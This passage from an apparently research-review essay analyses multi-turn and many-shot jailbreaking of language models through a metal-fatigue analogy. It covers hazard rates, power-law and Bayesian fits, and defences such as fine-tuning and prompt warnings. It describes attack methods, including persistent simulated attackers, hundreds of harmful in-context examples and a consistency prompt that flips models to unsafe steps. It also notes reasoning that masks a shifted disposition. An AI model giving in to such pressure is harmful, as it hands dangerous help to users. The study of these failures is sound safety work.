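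Both patterns appear in a medical test by Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*. They wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a user with a serious illness announces a plan to self-treat, asks for help with medication, and then asks two follow-up questions. Eight models each went through all 500, and the user's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and two physicians who checked a sample agreed with 94% of its labels. Their counts give the following hazards for a first unsafe reply:

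| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 26% (1,054 of 4,000) | 54% (1,585 of 2,946) | 17% (225 of 1,361) |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 89% | 66% |

The jump at turn 2 can't come from sorting. It could be weakening, but the second message was also a different kind of push from the first. After a safe first reply, 80% of replies were unsafe when the follow-up asked what other people do, but only 22% were unsafe when it asked about getting the drug from a pharmacy. Both groups of conversations had the same number of exposures, so in this test the kind of message made a large difference that wear from the single earlier turn can't explain.

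Jamil and Schmitt suggest that the models gave too little weight to the plan the user had announced at the start. If so, the problem is close to the opposite of accumulated damage. The follow-up questions are often harmless on their own, and the model fails because the earlier turn has too little effect on it.

Sorting accounts for part of the fall at turn 3. Gemini had few conversations left by then, while Grok had many. If every model had kept its turn-2 hazard, this change in the mix would have lowered the average from 54% to about 45%. It fell to 17% instead, with declines in all eight models. Sorting among scenarios could explain some of the remaining drop, because a model that has refused twice is probably facing a scenario it handles well.

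A longer experiment has a similar early peak. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested eight models on a version of the marshmallow test. On each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one at the end. Agents took the small reward on the first step in 6.2% of the 84,540 runs, and had taken it by the last step in 17.6%. The average hazard after step 1 was therefore only about 0.7% per step.

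The researchers told some agents to act as a child and others as an adult, and the "children" had almost nine times the odds of taking the reward at any given step. In such a mixture, failures would be common early and rare later even if no agent changed.

Unlike the other models, two small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, had a second burst of failures late in the run, which is the nearest thing to wear-out in the experiment. Boredom and exhaustion were the main reason given in 19.7% of failures in the last six steps, compared with 10.6% overall. Bogdanov and colleagues doubt that the models were depleted and think it more likely that they had learned how people write about waiting. Taking a marshmallow too soon is also very different from helping someone build a weapon. In addition, each agent could see which step it was on, so a late step was not quite the same exposure as an early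 one.

### Fifty-one replies under pressure

The most direct evidence on safety under much longer pressure comes from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026). The study tested three models with public weights (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B). Each model was given two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

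They count depth in messages, with the opening request at depth 0. Replies fall at odd depths, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. For the short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every message and followed all the branches, which gave 2,048 paths in each of ten repetitions. Following every branch is impossible at depth 101, so they sampled 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request.

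The first three columns of figures below show the share of replies that Llama Guard judged safe. The last two show the average fraction of the remaining safety lost with each reply, calculated from those shares.

| Model and request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply | Loss per reply, 1st to 6th | Loss per reply, 6th to 51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1.1% |
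| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% | 11% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% | 16% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% | 15% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% | 12% | 0.8% |

Salmani and Lewis kept scoring after the first unsafe reply, so a conversation could fail on its third reply and count as safe again on its fourth. Their figures are therefore not survival rates, which would fall even if every reply had the same independent chance of being unsafe. In that case, the share of safe replies at each turn would stay flat. It fell by about half within six replies, so something about the later turns was different.

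The share of safe replies can fall even if a model doesn't weaken before its first failure. The model might have the same chance of giving in at every reply and then stay compliant once it has given in, perhaps because it treats its own unsafe reply as evidence of how to behave. For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, a 13% chance of this lasting change at each reply takes the safe share from 90% on the first reply to 46% by the sixth. Gemma's figures on the same request fit this explanation even better, since 15% of its first replies were unsafe and the remaining safe share then fell by 15% with each reply.

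But the same calculation doesn't fit the long conversations. At a 13% failure rate per reply, only about 0.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies should still be safe at depth 101. The actual figure was 28%. In all six rows, failures slow down in this way, whereas wear-out would have made them speed up.

Sorting could explain the slowdown if some conversations are much more robust than others, but so could recovery. If each safe reply has a 16% chance of being followed by an unsafe one, and each unsafe reply has a 6% chance of being followed by a safe one, the share of safe replies falls from 90% to 46% and then levels off at 28%. Those two constant chances match all three of GPT-OSS-20B's figures on the medical request. But they would make the curve flat after about 20 replies, whereas Salmani and Lewis describe a slow decline that continues, so constant chances can't fully explain the pattern.

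The hazard shows some sign of rising near the start. In four of the six rows, nearly all the first replies were safe, and the models then lost 9% to 16% of their remaining safety per reply. A constant chance of flipping would have produced more failures on the first reply. As in the medical test by Jamil and Schmitt, the hazard seems to rise early and then slow down. The early rise might come from weakening or from more effective messages.

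To check whether the simulated user was simply pushing harder, Salmani and Lewis also ran Llama Guard on the user's messages, which generally grew safer as the conversation went on. After depth 30 to 40, Llama Guard rated about half or more of them safe for much of the time, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Openly harmful requests therefore can't explain the continuing decline.

The check has a gap, which is acknowledged in the paper. A message such as "go on" looks harmless to a classifier but still pursues the original request. The experiment also used only one automated judge, Llama Guard, and no human reviewers. If Llama Guard is stricter on long hostile conversations, some of the decline would come from the judge. With only two requests and no friendly conversation of the same length for comparison, the experiment establishes that safety can fall a long way under sustained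 pressure, but not how much of the fall is due to accumulated exposure.

### Eight rounds of doubt

Survival analysis can also help identify which exposures are dangerous. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied nine models that had answered a factual question correctly and then faced up to eight messages disputing the answer. Some messages asked "Are you sure?", while others claimed expertise, expressed hurt or suggested a particular wrong answer. A conversation failed at the model's first incorrect answer. The dataset covers 700 questions and 36,951 turns.

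For each turn, they measured how far the user's new message was in meaning from the previous one. They turned each message into a vector, or list of numbers, and calculated 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They also added up these distances from the start of the conversation to get a second measure, cumulative drift.

Abrupt shifts were associated with a much higher risk of failure. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio was about 4.7, where 1 would mean no effect. Cumulative drift appeared to protect the models, lengthening the expected time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually. In the analogy, a large jump in load would harm a model, while a long history of loading would help it, which is the reverse of what happens to an axle.

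Part of the protective effect may come from how cumulative drift is measured. The distances are never negative, so the total can only grow, and longer conversations have more turns to add to it. A model that survives eight rounds will usually have a higher total than one that fails on the second, even if drift has no effect on either. Comparing conversations at the same turn removes this problem, but the conversations that have already survived several large shifts are still likely to be the ones that were robust to begin with. The paper also describes its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift and reports that this group had a median survival of only 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

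The harm from abrupt shifts is more plausible, but it also has a rival explanation. The benchmark has only eight kinds of follow-up, so the size of a shift depends largely on which kind follows which. A large shift may often occur when an especially persuasive message arrives.

Li and colleagues describe the risk of failure as accelerating, which would indicate wear-out. Their main evidence is that models such as the Weibull, which stretch or shrink the time to failure, predicted survival much better than Cox models, which multiply a baseline hazard (the average prediction errors were about 0.18 and 0.34). But a Cox model's baseline hazard can take any shape, including a rising one, so its poor predictions don't show that the hazard rises. The fitted Weibull shape parameter would help to show whether it does, but the paper doesn't report it.

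Their results do make it unlikely that all conversations share a single constant hazard. They built a monitor that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns. It raised an alarm in 76% of the test conversations that went on to fail, typically two turns before the failure, and in 19% of those that didn't. Some conversations are clearly more dangerous than others, and that is when average hazards mislead. A model that abandons a correct answer about chemistry under pressure may still keep refusing a harmful request.

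### How much do extra attempts explain?

Researchers often report that attacks on safety training succeed more often over several turns than in a single prompt. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% in one turn and 86% within five, and suggests that extended interactions erode a model's defences. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 88% of the time, so repeated chances alone could produce the whole increase.

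Repeated chances could also account for much less of the rise. The 88% figure holds only if every harmful request has the same 35% chance of working on each attempt. If 35% of requests always worked and the rest never did, five attempts would still succeed only 35% of the time, and the rise to 86% would need some other cause. Any variation between requests brings the expected figure below 88%. To find out what the conversation adds, researchers have to measure how often a single-turn attack succeeds when it also gets five attempts.

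*SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that a multi-turn attack counted as successful whenever any of its N turns works should be compared with a single-turn attack given N attempts. A multi-turn attack that does worse than this single-turn baseline has gained nothing from the conversation. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly notes that a method may look better because of "simply a larger search budget".

Sampling many replies to a single prompt isolates the effect of repeated chances. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) examines how many replies it would take for an unsafe one to appear. Earlier replies don't enter the context, so the model's alignment can't weaken from one reply to the next. The count gives a baseline for comparison with a real conversation.

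Other researchers think resampling is not the main cause. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that many failures depend on the accumulated history. They found that models' internal representations moved steadily away from those associated with refusal as conversations went on. This is good evidence that weakening can happen. But the researchers controlled the conversations to cause it, so we can't infer from the result how much of the failure rate in ordinary multi-turn tests comes from weakening and how much from extra attempts.

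### Rare failures at scale

Repeated chances would be a serious problem even if no model ever weakened. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare worst-case behaviours will occur when people query a model billions of times a day. A safety test of a thousand prompts might find none of these behaviours.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures before they happen. For each query they estimate p, the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one failure among n separate queries is then

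1 - (1 - p₁)(1 - p₂)...(1 - pₙ)

This is one minus the probability of survival, calculated over queries instead of turns. Much of the risk tends to come from a few queries. A single query with a 5% chance of failure adds more risk than 999 queries with a one-in-100,000 chance each, which together add about 1%.

The forecast therefore concentrates on the worst queries. The highest p rises as the number of queries grows, and Jones and colleagues found that its negative logarithm shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in 100 million chance of failure and the worst of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. The base-10 negative logarithm has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so it should next fall to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have about a one in 32,000 chance of failure, and the worst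 of 100,000 about one in 2,400.

The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When it used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. It underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. The total risk can also be high even when no individual query works often.

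In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that the queries people send after release resemble those in the test. Attackers who learn from each refusal would break that assumption, and the study did not include them. It also did not include conversations. Each query is separate, so it cannot affect the next one.

The nearest equivalent in metal is the lower fatigue strength of thick steel bars. A larger set of queries, like a larger volume of steel, is more likely to contain a bad flaw, and the flaw was there before anyone applied a load.

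## Many examples in one context

A single prompt can contain hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly. Researchers have measured the effect of such prompts more precisely than that of any other form of accumulated pressure. They write all the examples, add a new request at the end and look at one reply. This avoids two of the problems that make long conversations hard to interpret. The model has one chance to fail whether the prompt contains two examples or 200, and conversations prone to early failure don't drop out of the sample. If failure becomes more likely as the number of examples grows, either the examples or the extra length must have caused it.

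### A power law for bad examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. Their prompts showed an assistant helping with harmful requests, insulting users or giving a psychopath's answers on a yes-or-no personality test. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On the personality test, about 128 examples were enough for all five models.

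Counting bad replies is uninformative while they are still very rare. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so the researchers could read off the probability of a particular harmful one even when the model would almost never have produced it. They used the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 6.9 for a chance of one in a thousand, 0.69 for an even chance and 0 for certainty. Averaged over many requests, it fell as a power law:

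−log P = C n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of examples. C sets how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start, a sets how quickly the model picks up the pattern, and K is a floor. If K is zero, enough examples make the reply almost certain. If K is 0.69, its probability levels off at about one half.

If K is 0, C is 6.9 and a is 0.5, the formula gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.1% after one example, 3% after 4, 18% after 16 and 50% after 100.

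Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when the examples taught something harmless, such as answering trivia or logic questions. They suspect that in-context learning produces the curve in both the harmful and harmless cases. Among Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, the larger ones had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to pick up the bad behaviour. Larger models are also better at learning from examples on many other tasks.

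As safety training went on, C rose, so a harmful reply became less likely at any given number of examples. The exponent a did not fall, so each further example was as effective as before. The researchers then trained models on prompts with up to ten bad examples followed by a proper reply, and tested some of them with up to 30 examples. This training also raised C but barely changed a.

In the example above, doubling C to 13.8 cuts the chance of a harmful reply after one example from one in a thousand to one in a million, but it only raises the number of examples needed for an even chance from 100 to 400. Halving the exponent to 0.25 instead leaves the chance after one example unchanged but raises the number needed to 10,000. Anil and colleagues therefore doubt that training which only raises C is a long-term solution, although it may be enough for a model whose context is too short to hold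 the extra examples.

### The many-shot curve and the S-N curve

With K at zero, the many-shot law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, like Basquin's law. But the many-shot curve relates the number of exposures to the chance of a bad reply for one kind of load, whereas an S-N curve relates the load level to the number of cycles to failure. To get a true S-N curve for a model, an engineer would have to collect examples of different strengths and find how many of each it takes to make the model fail.

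The arithmetic does carry over in one respect, because on both lines the count depends on the height raised to the power of one over the slope. This is why halving the load on a metal can lengthen its life a thousandfold. Likewise, if safety training doubled C, a model with an exponent of 0.1 would need about a thousand times as many examples. Raising C is a weak defence only when the exponent is large, but larger models tend to have larger exponents.

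### Examples as evidence

A power law describes the curve but doesn't explain it. One explanation is that the model treats each example as evidence about which behaviour fits the text. Suppose a model has learned about two kinds of assistant from its training data, one that refuses harmful requests and one that grants them. Before the model reads any examples, safety training has made the refusing kind far more probable. This starting probability is the prior.

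An example of a granted request is more likely to occur in a text about the compliant assistant than in one about the refusing assistant. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, says to multiply the odds of compliance by the ratio of those two likelihoods. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so if every example is equally informative,

log-odds after n examples = log-odds of the prior + n × w

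where w is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The behaviour flips when the evidence has cancelled the prior and the sum crosses zero.

Suppose the prior for compliance is 0.1%, which is −6.9 in log-odds, and each example adds 0.05. The sum reaches zero after 6.9/0.05, or about 138 examples. If more safety training lowers the prior to 0.001%, or −11.5 in log-odds, the flip comes after about 230. The chance of compliance in between is as follows:

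| Examples | Prior of 0.1% | Prior of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.15% |
| 150 | 64% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 96% | 18% |
| 250 | 99.6% | 73% |
| 300 | 99.97% | 97% |

In a test without examples, the second model would appear a hundred times safer than the first. When examples are added, its curve has the same shape as the first model's but is shifted 92 examples later.

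The flip looks sudden, much as a fatigued part seems to break without warning, but the cause is different. A crack grows faster as it lengthens. In the table, every example adds the same 0.05 to the log-odds, and the curve is steep in the middle only because a fixed step in log-odds moves a probability much further near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

### Testing the Bayesian account

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula that they could fit to real curves. With two behaviours, the probability that the model gives to the next example is

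p = [ρ₁P₁^(sn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(sn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(sn) + ρ₂P₂^(sn)]

The ρ terms are the priors of the two behaviours. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each behaviour assigns to an example like those in the prompt, and s measures how much the model learns from each example. The result is a weighted average of P₁ and P₂, and the weight shifts towards the better-fitting behaviour as n grows. The evidence per example, w in the simpler version, is s log(P₁/P₂).

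In terms of the formula, safety training might lower the prior of the harmful behaviour, which only delays the flip. Or it might change P or s, so that the model represents the behaviour poorly or no longer learns it from examples. To find out which, Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version that had been through Meta's instruction and safety training. The trained version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the probability of that behaviour still approached its maximum in both versions. Training had therefore done little to make the behaviour harder to learn in context.

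Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial data from five known sources, then trained them further on one of those sources. A little further training changed the models' priors but left their knowledge of the other four sources mostly intact. Extensive further training suppressed that knowledge too, although larger models needed more of it. The researchers suggest that instruction training may be too small a share of total training to suppress knowledge in this way.

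The Bayesian law fits well, but so do others. Across seven models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, the average error was about 16% for the Bayesian law and for a logistic curve, and about 17% for the power law. Most of the differences between laws were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law was better at forecasting. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve from the small artificial models, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian.

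Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the account in more detail on small models. They asked questions of the form "would you say this?" about statements typical of a narcissist, a psychopath or a moral nihilist, after up to 128 examples of answers in character. They also pushed the models directly by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations, a method called steering. Their formula is

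log-odds = b + d·m + g·N^(1−a)

where b is the prior, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and d and g are fitted constants. Because a is above zero, evidence accumulates sub-linearly, which means that each example adds less than the one before.

The chance of an in-character answer followed an S-shaped curve, as the formula predicts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions on data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual behaviour, and it did about as well for two other models with 7 and 9 billion weights. A check on a 70-billion-weight Llama also gave 0.98, though that model took on the character after only a few examples. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take to flip the answers, with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B.

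Bigelow and colleagues got the 0.98 by leaving out certain steering strengths and predicting those from the others, so it doesn't show that a short context can forecast a long one. They also assumed the power law in their formula and fitted averages over many questions. The questions asked for yes-or-no answers about character, which are far simpler than helping with a weapon.

Even so, their flip points are the nearest thing to an S-N curve for a language model. At each steering strength, a certain number of examples flips the behaviour, and stronger steering lowers that number. Strong enough steering flips it with no examples, which corresponds to exceeding a part's static strength. The match is imperfect because steering stays constant instead of varying with each example. It is closer to a steady tension in a part, which reduces the alternating load the part can bear.

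Safety training looks more effective than it did in the table if evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If it grows with the square root of that number, at a rate that again puts the first flip at 138 examples, the first example adds 0.59 to the log-odds and the hundredth adds only 0.03. Lowering the prior from 0.1% to 0.001% then postpones the flip to about 384 examples, compared with 230 under steady evidence.

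### Damage or inference?

If each example adds a fixed amount of evidence, the Bayesian account has the same arithmetic as Miner's rule. Say that weak examples add 0.05 to the log-odds and strong ones add 0.1. Starting from −6.9, it takes 138 weak examples or 69 strong ones to flip the model. A mixture flips it when

n_weak/138 + n_strong/69 = 1

The sub-linear version breaks the rule, because later examples count for less. Whether the order of the examples matters is a separate question.

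One could reasonably call this damage, because earlier exposures raise the chance of failure, the effect builds up, and a large enough total produces behaviour that the developers trained the model to avoid. The resulting answer is equally harmful to the user whether or not the mechanism resembles a crack.

The argument against the fatigue analogy is that the model is doing what it was trained to do, which is to infer how a text should continue. The same ability lets it label customer complaints after seeing a dozen labelled ones, and nobody would call that damage. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, performance on harmless tasks follows the same law as performance on harmful ones. Larger models, which are generally more capable, flip after fewer examples, as expected if flipping depends on skill at learning from examples.

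Formulas with no Bayesian content fit the results as well as Bayesian ones do, so a good fit to a Bayesian formula can't settle the matter. A more direct test is to change what the examples mean while keeping their wording. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, using eight pieces of reckless advice about money or sport. One version of the prompt presented the advice as an assistant's earlier answers, and the other presented the same text as excerpts from documents for the model to consult. They then asked unrelated questions, such as how to cope with loneliness after moving abroad, and counted how often the answers were misaligned.

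With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the advice raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions more in the first version than in the second, by 30 percentage points for financial advice and 32 for sports advice. All ten sets of examples showed this gap. When the advice was presented as documents, it had almost no effect, and the rate stayed below 1%. If exposure to harmful text caused the misaligned answers, the documents should have raised the rate too.

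Liu and colleagues then asked Gemini to continue in the manner of the documents. When the documents gave bad financial advice, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 0% to 54%. The same instruction with safe advice of the same length produced no misaligned answers. The effect therefore required both the bad advice and the instruction to imitate it.

A defender of the damage view can fairly reply that documents aren't a load, just as a weight on the ground next to an axle doesn't wear out the axle, however heavy it is. But this reply concedes that whether a paragraph is a load on a language model depends on how the model interprets it, and two models may interpret it differently. An engineer can tell whether a weight rests on an axle without considering interpretation at all. When Liu and colleagues placed the same advice in the output of a software tool and asked the models to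 continue the pattern, Gemini still went along with it, while Grok 4.1 almost always declined.

Inference therefore seems a better description of what happens than damage, though adding up the examples as if each did some damage still works for measuring how much a model can take. Liu and colleagues add that ordinary instruction-following would predict much of what they saw, so their results don't identify a mechanism inside the model.

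### Flattening the curve

If the effect is in-context learning, a defence that removed it might also remove a model's ability to learn useful things from examples. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) avoided this problem, at least in a small model, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained a long run of bad examples followed by a proper reply, and others were ordinary chats and number puzzles. Similar training in the 2024 study had left the exponent almost unchanged.

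This time the slope changed too. On three of four test sets, additional examples no longer made the bad reply more likely. After 48 examples of insults, the original model gave an acceptable reply only 3% to 4% of the time, while the fine-tuned one did so 97% to 100% of the time, depending on which AI judge scored the replies. The researchers think their results differed from the earlier study's because their training prompts used a variety of formats.

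The fine-tuned model could still learn from examples. It did as well as the original on a puzzle that it could solve only by working out the rule from the prompt. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Its style was somewhat worse, since the AI judges preferred the original model's replies in ordinary conversation by more than two to one.

On the fourth test set the slope was shallower but still there. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that failures would begin at around 256 examples, which would need about four times the model's context window. That is reassuring for this model, but less so for one with a window a hundred times longer. Testing 48 examples can't show whether a line that looks flat would stay flat for thousands.

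Adding a warning to the prompt takes less work than fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues put a caution before and after a prompt with 205 bad examples, and the rate of harmful replies on one set of requests fell from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals instead lowered it only to 54%. Liu and colleagues used a system message (an instruction from the developer that takes priority over the user's text) to tell Gemini to treat a block of text as untrusted evidence. In four tests, misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to none in 105. In Bayesian terms, a clear statement about what the examples are can outweigh a great many of them. Neither team showed that such warnings hold up against someone trying to get past them, and Liu and colleagues say theirs is not a general defence.

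### Models from 2026

Later results don't show that models are generally becoming more resistant to harmful examples. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports one of the steepest increases in failure rate as examples are added. GPT-5.4 never failed in 50 tries without harmful examples, but failed 28% of the time with one, 56% with two, 54% with three, 70% with four and 94% with five. From the first example to the fifth, the log-odds of failure rose by an average of about 0.9 per example, 18 times the rate assumed in the table above.

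The average hides large differences between requests. Easy ones reached their maximum after a single harmful example, while hard ones needed all five. A gradual average can therefore result from several abrupt flips at different points. The prompts were also designed to defeat safety training, so the curve is weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 would respond to bad examples it came across by chance.

In other tests, bad examples alone hardly affected some models. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models 100 scenarios, each with a record of three harmful earlier steps. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose an unsafe next step. Adding one sentence that asked them to stay consistent with what came before raised the rate of unsafe choices to between 91% and 98%. With no unsafe choices in 100 scenarios, the original rate was probably below 3%, so the sentence added at least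 5.8 to the log-odds. An increase of 5.8 would take 116 examples at the rate in the table. The sentence's effect looks more like that of one heavy load than like fatigue, although the harmful record supplied the pattern to follow.

Liu and colleagues found no effect of their eight examples on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, in a small test of 32 answers per model and condition. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most affected model, didn't follow the 2024 pattern. Its rate of misaligned answers was about 40% with two to eight examples of bad financial advice, then fell to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The researchers used a single set of examples to measure these rates, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt might explain the decline. Still, it is hard to reconcile any theory of damage with failures that become less common as the load increases.

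It doesn't fit the simple Bayesian account either, because with only two possible behaviours, more bad examples can only favour the bad one. Adding a third possibility would change that, because sixty-four pieces of terrible advice in a row are also good evidence that somebody is testing the model or trying to manipulate it. A model that infers this has a reason to refuse.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) contains a hint of this. Kaplan placed 100 medical exchanges in the context of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, and presented them as the model's own earlier replies. When all 100 contained subtly harmful advice, the model gave no harmful answers to the 194 new medical questions it answered. Its score on a separate test of self-interested behaviour was within a percentage point of its score after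 100 correct exchanges. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned being tested for 75% of the questions after harmful examples, compared with 39% after correct ones.

The harmful examples did often make the model keep reasoning until it reached its length limit. It left 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered, but answered all of them after correct examples. A test that counts only harmful answers would miss this failure.

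Kaplan also fine-tuned the same model on harmful medical advice, so we can roughly compare changing the context with changing the weights. With reasoning on, a model trained only on harmful advice scored 12 points worse on self-interest than one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the gap was 43 points. When three quarters of the training advice was harmful, the gap was barely detectable with reasoning on and about 30 points with it off. Reasoning can therefore hide a large change, and Kaplan ran the 100-example test only with reasoning on, so the examples may also have changed the model while reasoning kept the change out of its answers.

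## Long conversations with no attacker

Most people who talk with a chatbot for hours aren't trying to defeat its safety training. They may be fixing a program, planning a trip or talking through a divorce. If models still behave worse as such conversations go on, the reason might be the length, the subject, or the way the user and the model influence each other.

### Length alone

There is little evidence on whether a long, harmless chat alone makes a model more willing to grant a harmful request. In tests on agents, neutral padding made some models refuse more harmful tasks and others fewer. Salmani and Lewis did not compare their hostile chats with harmless ones. The best measurements therefore concern competence (whether a model can do a task) rather than values (whether it keeps to its intended behaviour when it could do otherwise).

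Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when they receive a task in instalments. They took 600 instructions from standard tests of programming, arithmetic, database queries and similar work, and split each one into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers over the next few turns.

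A second AI model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. As a control, Laban and Hayashi put all the pieces into a single prompt as a list. Models then kept 95.1% of their original score, which suggests that splitting the instruction lost very little information and that nearly all of the drop came from spreading it over several turns.

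Repeated chances can't explain the fall, because here they helped the models. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model that guessed wrong on turn 2 could still succeed on turn 5.

The pattern doesn't look much like slow wear either. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and Hayashi split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. The loss already appeared with two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. If each turn did some damage, eight turns should have been much worse than two.

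The models could still do the tasks, but less reliably. When a model tried the same instruction ten times, its near-best score (the 90th percentile) was only 16% lower when the instruction was spread over several turns than when it was given all at once. The gap between its near-best and near-worst scores more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi trace this to models that answer before they have all the facts, fill the gaps with guesses and then rely on those guesses. Models that reason before answering did no better.

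They also tried repeating every piece of the instruction in a last message at the end of the conversation. These are average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks:

| | Full instruction | All pieces in one prompt | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, then all repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

The last column is the most relevant to the fatigue analogy. The final message contained everything the model needed, as the single prompt did, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. Restating the full task didn't undo the effect of the earlier turns, and the most likely cause is the model's own premature answers. This is damage to the model's competence rather than its alignment.

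Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models' abilities are intact, and that performance drops over the interaction because the models misjudge what the user wants. They report that a method aimed at this mismatch recovers much of the lost performance.

There is some evidence that the values models express can change over a conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models gave substantially different answers to a moral dilemma after ten rounds of discussion. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes a similar shift in models' stated beliefs as context accumulates, and adds that memory features amplify it. But the arguments and examples in these conversations could have caused the changes,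 so neither result shows that a conversation about nothing in particular would have the same effect.

### The kind of conversation

Developers train a model to speak as one particular character, a helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure how far a model has moved from this character. They told three models with public weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how assistant-like the model's internal state is.

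They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of subject. The models stayed near their default when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI is self-aware. This happened in all three models, and with three different AI models playing the user.

Conversations of similar length thus ended very differently, which is hard to explain by length alone. A count of turns leaves out their content, much as a count of an axle's rotations leaves out the load it carries.

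Lu and colleagues also tested what determines the position. Let x_t be the position of the model's reply on turn t, and u_t the user's message just before it. Here are two simple possibilities:

x_t = x_(t-1) + f(u_t)

x_t = f(u_t)

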